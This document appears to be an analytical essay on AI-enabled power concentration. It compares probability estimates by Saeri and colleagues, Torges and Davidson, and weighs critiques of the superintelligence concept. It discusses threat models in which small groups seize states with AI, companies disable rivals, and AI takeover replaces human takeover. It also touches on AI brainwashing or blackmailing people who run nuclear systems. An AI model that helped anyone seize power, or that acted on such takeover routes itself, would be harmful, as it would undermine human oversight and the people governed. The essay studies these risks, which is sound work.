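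### Where the experts agreed, and why they were worried

One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. Others pointed to economies of scale in compute, advantages that grow with access to the best models, and the way commercial and political power reinforce each other. Developers can reduce some other risks through training, for example by teaching a model to refuse to help with a weapon, but training doesn't change who owns the model.

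The ratings fit this reasoning only loosely. With safeguards, participants' estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about two-fifths for power centralisation and slightly more for weapons and dangerous capabilities. It fell clearly further for racing, by more than half. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the safeguards vague, so participants may have been imagining different policies.

Participants agreed strongly that ordinary users of AI would be extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. They agreed much less about the chance of catastrophe, and this was one of the risks on which they differed most. The average estimate of 18% doesn't show how far apart they were, since it would have been the same if a quarter of the experts had said 60% and the rest 4%.

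For most of the 24 risks, the specialists said that developers of general-purpose AI, governments and other regulators were mainly responsible for prevention. This is awkward when the risk is concentration of power, because AI companies and governments are also the most likely to end up with too much of it.

### Fewer than 25 people

Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, asks the much stricter question of how likely it is that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. By control he means that a group can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. This includes a group that set the goals of the AI systems running the world and then retired, but not gradual disempowerment that nobody planned. The limit of 25 puts a number on the "very small number of people" in Stead and Hobbs' definition, and it applies to all the partners in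 a coalition together.

Torges puts the probability of extreme concentration of power at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. He considers the leaders of the most advanced autocracy, the most advanced democracy and the leading AI companies, and coalitions between them. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Scenarios that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%. Torges puts this low mainly because he thinks a company's own government would notice its growing power and be able to stop it. The US government's treatment of Anthropic in June supports this view.

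Torges gives a 2–10% probability to an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, one of the two routes he considers most likely. An autocrat already controls the army, faces few checks and could easily take over the country's AI projects, so this route needs no coup. Autocracies are behind in AI, but they might catch up by stealing models, sabotaging rivals, finding a different technical approach or investing on a huge scale. Torges thinks their chances improve if superintelligence comes late, because industrial capacity would then matter more.

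The other is a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. The company has AI that the government lacks, and the government has the army and the power to shut the company down. Such an alliance would also undermine the division of responsibility that the Delphi experts favoured, since the regulator and the developer would be on the same side.

Torges adds a route to extreme concentration that earlier work didn't cover, in which the leaders of the most powerful states make a deal. This complicates the case for international agreements. An agreement to share power could prevent a war, but if a handful of leaders made it and controlled its enforcement, they could also use it to exclude everyone else.

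### How Torges reached 23%

For each route, Torges set a range that contains most of his credence, using both a direct guess and a simple model whose inputs were guesses about smaller steps. Breaking a route into steps adds no data, but it can expose an inconsistency, such as an overall guess that is higher than the chance of one necessary step.

Torges then added up the midpoints of the ranges. Adding is reasonable because only one group can end up in control of the future, so the routes are mutually exclusive. Using midpoints is more questionable. The midpoint of 2–10% is 6%, but someone who thinks the true value is as likely to be double their best guess as half of it would use the geometric mean, which is about 4.5%. If every range were proportionally as wide as this one, using geometric means would reduce the total from 23% to 17%. Torges accepts that the total could be a few points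 lower, and says that routes he left out might raise it to about 25%.

A bigger uncertainty is whether some country would gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world, since every route except the deal between leading states depends on it. Torges assumes a 70% chance of this. If the chance were 35%, the total would fall to roughly 12%. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, the chance is probably well below 70%.

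### From a conditional figure to an overall one

The 23% applies only if both of Torges's conditions hold. To get the overall chance of reaching this outcome through such a future, multiply three numbers:

overall chance = chance that superintelligence arrives × chance that alignment is solved if it does × 23%

The chances of arrival and of solved alignment in this table are illustrations, not forecasts.

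| Chance of superintelligence this century | Alignment solved: 80% | Alignment solved: 50% | Alignment solved: 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | 10% | 4% |
| 60% | 11% | 7% | 3% |
| 30% | 6% | 3% | 1% |

The figures in the right-hand column are low because alignment usually fails in those scenarios, and AI takeover could then replace human takeover as the main danger. The table leaves out cases in which a small group takes power with weaker or only mostly obedient AI, so the overall chance would be somewhat higher than it shows for any pair of inputs.

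The three numbers also affect one another. Researchers would have less time to solve alignment if superintelligence arrived soon, while Torges thinks a later arrival would give an autocracy a better chance of overtaking the democracies. The 23% should therefore change with the expected date, for example between 2028 and 2080.

### Other estimates answer other questions

In 2025, when Forethought published its report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson called the risk comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. His estimate of a 10% chance of such a coup can be compared with the other two figures.

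| Estimate | Event | Period | Conditions | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Power centralisation does catastrophic harm | 2025–2030 | No new safeguards | 18% |
| Davidson | A small group seizes a state with the help of AI | 30 years | None stated | 10% |
| Torges | Fewer than 25 people control the future | This century | Superintelligence arrives and alignment is solved | 23% |

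Torges gives control of the whole future more than twice the probability that Davidson gives the seizure of one state. But Torges's estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives and obeys, covers a longer period, and includes autocrats already in office. With a 60% chance of superintelligence and a 50% chance of alignment, his overall figure would be 7%, below Davidson's.

*concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* describes a simulation of AI companies' growing power. Its main concern is that ordinary people will lose their bargaining power once AI can do their work. It cites a McKinsey estimate that existing technology could automate 57% of American working hours. Torges wouldn't count this loss of bargaining power as extreme concentration unless fewer than 25 people ended up in charge.

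### What are these numbers worth?

Hadshar notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, so forecasters have plenty of evidence about how rulers gain and keep power within a state. But nobody has ever gone from ruling one country to ruling all of them, the step Torges's 70% estimate is mostly about. No country even earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%.

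Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to give probabilities for AI catastrophes, in which they include permanent human disempowerment. They argue that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that support for one step isn't support for the whole path. They add that blocking one path lowers the risk from that path, but other paths may share the same weaknesses. If a government responded to the danger from AI companies by putting the best models under the president's direct control, the 8% for company leaders would fall and the figure for heads of government would probably rise, but a list of separate probabilities can't show whether the total would go up or down.

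The estimates aren't independent either. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* names only three organisations that do much of the work on this problem, including the author's own. Torges builds on Forethought's coup report and on Hadshar's article, so his agreement with them that the risk is substantial is weaker evidence than an independent researcher's would be. It would also be hard to tell which estimates were right. Torges's forecast may not be settled until the end of the century, and a group that ruled behind the scenes might make sure nobody could identify it.

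For these reasons I wouldn't treat 23% as more reliable than 10% or 40%. The comparison between routes is more useful, because an error in the 70% figure would raise or lower most of the routes' estimates together. Company leaders would still account for about a third of the risk, and routes involving heads of government for most of the rest. If that is roughly right, safeguards that give the executive branch more control over AI companies address the risk from company leaders but may increase the larger risk from heads of government.

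Numerical estimates also make it easier to find out why people disagree. Someone who accepted all of Torges's reasoning about politics but gave a country only a 10% chance of a decisive advantage would arrive at about 3% instead of 23%. Since the two would agree about coups and company executives, they should debate submarines, missile defences and how long a lead in AI can last.

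## Is superintelligence the wrong idea for studying power?

Torges's 23% applies only if superintelligence arrives, so it means little to critics who think superintelligence is the wrong thing to study. Some say the idea mainly helps the companies that promise to build it. Others say the idea rests on confusing intelligence with power, or that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to reason about it.

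### Who gains from the prediction?

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are building it, and that the warnings make them more powerful. If the technology could end the world, its builders look like guardians who need enormous investment and little interference. If it is coming whatever anyone does, a public debate about whether to build it seems pointless. Meanwhile, people pay less attention to the power that AI already gives to employers and the police. Amazon's warehouse workers, for example, carry devices that choose their routes and monitor their breaks.

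O'Sullivan's best example of power that already exists without superintelligence is the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. The board was responsible for restraining Altman. When it tried to remove him, employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them and Altman. Microsoft had no formal control over the board, but it was OpenAI's main funder and supplied its computers. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

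In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres objects that AI companies never asked for the public's consent. Altman said in 2016 that OpenAI planned to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, but it never did. Torres cites a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Torres infers that voters would probably end the project, which goes further than the survey because people can worry about a technology and still want it. The objection about consent doesn't depend on how people would vote, though.

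A claim can suit the people who make it and still be true. Altman would have reason to say that superintelligence was near whether or not it was, so his saying it is hardly evidence either way. The claim has to be judged on the arguments for it, which other people can check without trusting him.

O'Sullivan does argue against the prediction itself, writing that researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century and that the date has kept slipping. I. J. Good's forecast fits this pattern, but recent forecasts don't, since the expected wait on Metaculus's AGI questions fell from about 50 years to about five. O'Sullivan also thinks the prediction is self-fulfilling because it draws money and researchers away from other kinds of AI. This is a good argument against inevitability, because people could spend the money differently, but as long as they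 don't, the current spending makes superintelligence more likely.

The political objection is much stronger against warnings about extinction than against warnings about concentrated power. A warning about extinction can imply that the most careful company should build superintelligence before a careless one does, whereas a warning about concentrated power implies that even a careful company shouldn't have it. Torres, who is very hostile to the companies, also thinks that whoever controlled superintelligence could make their dominance permanent. Yoshua Bengio, an academic, fears that a few people controlling superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history, according to Journal of Democracy's *AI's High Stakes Risks for Democracy*.

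Rendall and colleagues point out that many of the experts who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction were independent of the industry, though they may not all be independent of one another. O'Sullivan notes that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have put a lot of money into AI safety research, and that the movement encourages its supporters to take jobs in government and at the leading AI companies.

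The claim that democracies must build superintelligence before China does suits American AI companies very well. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people connected with the United States are almost entirely responsible for the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. The political objection matters most here, because a government that believes the story may start the race.

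The evidence that superintelligence distracts governments is weaker. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) says that the threat of an AI apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation. O'Sullivan's examples include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned civil rights and labour but put its strongest obligations on developers of very large models. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, ending both kinds of protection. To show that concern about future harms displaces action on present ones, critics would need a case where a government dropped a rule about present harms because it was busy with future ones.

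The two sides also want some of the same things. O'Sullivan suggests putting important computing resources under public or cooperative ownership, requiring developers to demonstrate safety before deployment, and limiting the most dangerous research through international agreements. Restrepo, who takes AGI seriously, also suggests treating compute as a public resource.

### Intelligence and power

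In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their view that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are slippery concepts that have made it harder to think clearly about advanced AI. They instead distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People have much the same brains as their ancestors did 10,000 years ago, but far more power, because they have better tools and organisations. A brilliant AI could likewise be powerless if it had no access to money, machines or willing helpers.

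In a later companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages between a technical advance and its effects on society. Researchers improve a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make the most of them. Each stage has its own speed limits. Air traffic control, for instance, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though everyone can see the harm in the delay. AI couldn't remove such obstacles by improving its own design. Thorstad doubts that intelligence would keep growing faster and faster, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if it does.

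As of 2026, the evidence from outside software supports them. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models but employs more radiologists than before. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan says nobody seems to have identified an ability at which radiologists beat AI, and suggests a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Most larger French firms now use generative AI, but their productivity gains are still small.

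Software is different. An interview published by O'Reilly includes a prediction that it will be decades before developers routinely generate business software on the spot for each client. That may still be right about clients, but at Anthropic, Claude's share of the code written rose from a few per cent to over 80% in little more than a year. Anthropic made the tool and employed the people who used it, and it didn't need a regulator to approve the change or customers to put up with it.

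Narayanan and Kapoor stress that having access to a technology isn't the same as using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. People's habits had been the obstacle, and OpenAI removed it for hundreds of millions of people by changing a default. That is also a kind of power, and OpenAI didn't need governments or employers to cooperate in order to use it.

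Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. The first is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting world events. This has narrowly held so far, as the best AI systems roughly matched professionals in summer 2026. The second is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI outdid professional canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, but giving to charity isn't clearly against one's interests, so this doesn't refute the prediction. Still, AI's lead over elite debaters depended on its speed and volume, so human limits evidently matter more in persuasion than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

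In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accuses them of concluding that AI is like earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually. The criticism is fair, since a slow change can still be unprecedented. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. If they did, AI's intelligence would give it power because people had handed that power over, even though the executives would remain formally in charge.

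Whether slow adoption delays a change in power depends on who has to adopt the technology. Mass unemployment requires millions of employers to change how they work, so slow adoption is a strong reason to expect it later. A company that uses its best AI only internally, or an intelligence agency that uses it for hacking, doesn't have to wait for anyone else. Slow adoption elsewhere could even help such a group. If an executive's office adopted advanced AI in a month while courts and legislatures took ten years, the officials who are supposed to check the executive would fall further behind.

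Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can keep control of AI, and that this doesn't look especially hard. This is reassuring about AI takeover, but it leaves open which people would be in control. A president with an obedient AI workforce would fit their description of AI under human control. Their original essay accepts that normal technology in capitalist societies tends to bring inequality. Their argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt a sudden transformation of the economy, but hardly any reason to doubt that power could become concentrated within a company or a government.

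### Can anyone say what it is?

Fearon, who expects nuclear deterrence to survive advanced AI, also objects to the concept of superintelligence. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. He calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder rather than a definition.

Fearon compares some arguments about AI to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If someone worries that AI could break into a country's nuclear command system, the country could disconnect the system from outside networks. But then perhaps the AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run it. Fearon admits that he doesn't know what could be done about that, and adds that nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser problems. If AI can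 do anything the laws of physics allow, there are infinitely many threats and no defence against them. The only rational policy would be to destroy all research into such AI everywhere. Racing to build it first would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with it.

Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They give the example of viruses, which people would have struggled to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They are right that Fearon's question gives no reason to think superintelligence improbable. But their example doesn't show how probable it is either, and people could observe epidemics long before anyone knew what a virus was, whereas nobody has observed the effects of superintelligence.

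Fearon's objection is weaker against definitions based on performance. People in 1950 could have defined a chess program that beats every human player without being able to describe the moves it would choose. Genewein and colleagues similarly set a standard of performance by comparing a system with large groups of experts. That test would be expensive to run, but it is coherent. Passing it wouldn't show that a system could brainwash generals, so anyone who claims that has to argue for it separately.

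Fearon suggests beginning with what superintelligence couldn't do. It couldn't predict next week's lottery numbers, because the necessary information isn't available. He thinks it couldn't tell whether the United States and China will fight a war in 2028, for similar reasons. A brilliant design for a swarm of drones would still need factories to build the drones and an army to make thousands of decisions about how to use them, with people disagreeing at every step.

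Some of his limits come from mathematics. Arrow's theorem proves that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking can meet a short list of mild conditions, so even a superintelligence could not find such a method. However, one of the conditions is that there is no dictator, and a rule under which one person's ranking always wins meets all the others. The theorem therefore limits how well a superintelligence could reconcile everyone's wishes, but not how well it could carry out one person's.

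Assuming that a superintelligence has no limits also makes claims about power untestable. If every countermeasure fails by assumption, no evidence can count against the claim that the superintelligence's owner would rule the world. A claim can be tested if it names a specific route to power instead of assuming that superintelligence would find a way. For example, security experts can investigate whether a company three months ahead could disable its rivals' data centres.

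Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has some of the same problems. They call their thesis almost tautological, decline to describe the world of 2035, and say that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. But they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic is relevant to that condition, though people there still supervise most of the work.

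### Which claims need superintelligence?

Many of the claims about power and inequality survive all three objections because they need only weaker AI.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Owners of AI companies and chips gain wealth and influence | Today's AI |
| Employers and police monitor people more closely | Today's AI |
| An elected leader has every opponent investigated | AI that can do routine office work, and officials who allow it |
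| Most people lose influence because the state no longer needs their work | Roughly AGI |
| Nearly all income goes to owners of capital | AGI that can also do physical work, in large quantities |
| A small group seizes a state with an automated army | AI as good as top experts at a few skills, and capable robots |
| A state attacks a rival to stop it from getting ahead | Only the belief that superintelligence is near |
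| A company a few months ahead dominates the world | Superintelligence that arrives quickly |
| One state disarms another's nuclear forces | Superintelligence, and perhaps abilities that even it wouldn't have |

For the claims in the first three rows, the concept of superintelligence adds little and can be a distraction. A researcher can investigate whether a tax authority is targeting the opposition without deciding whether its software counts as superintelligent. The concept is hard to avoid in the last two rows, because those claims require more than a modest advantage over rivals.

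Weaker forms of AI will probably come first, and they could determine who controls the stronger ones. A leader who had already used ordinary AI to remove the checks on his office would face little opposition if superintelligence arrived later. O'Sullivan's question about who decides what to build therefore matters even more if superintelligence is coming, which he doubts.
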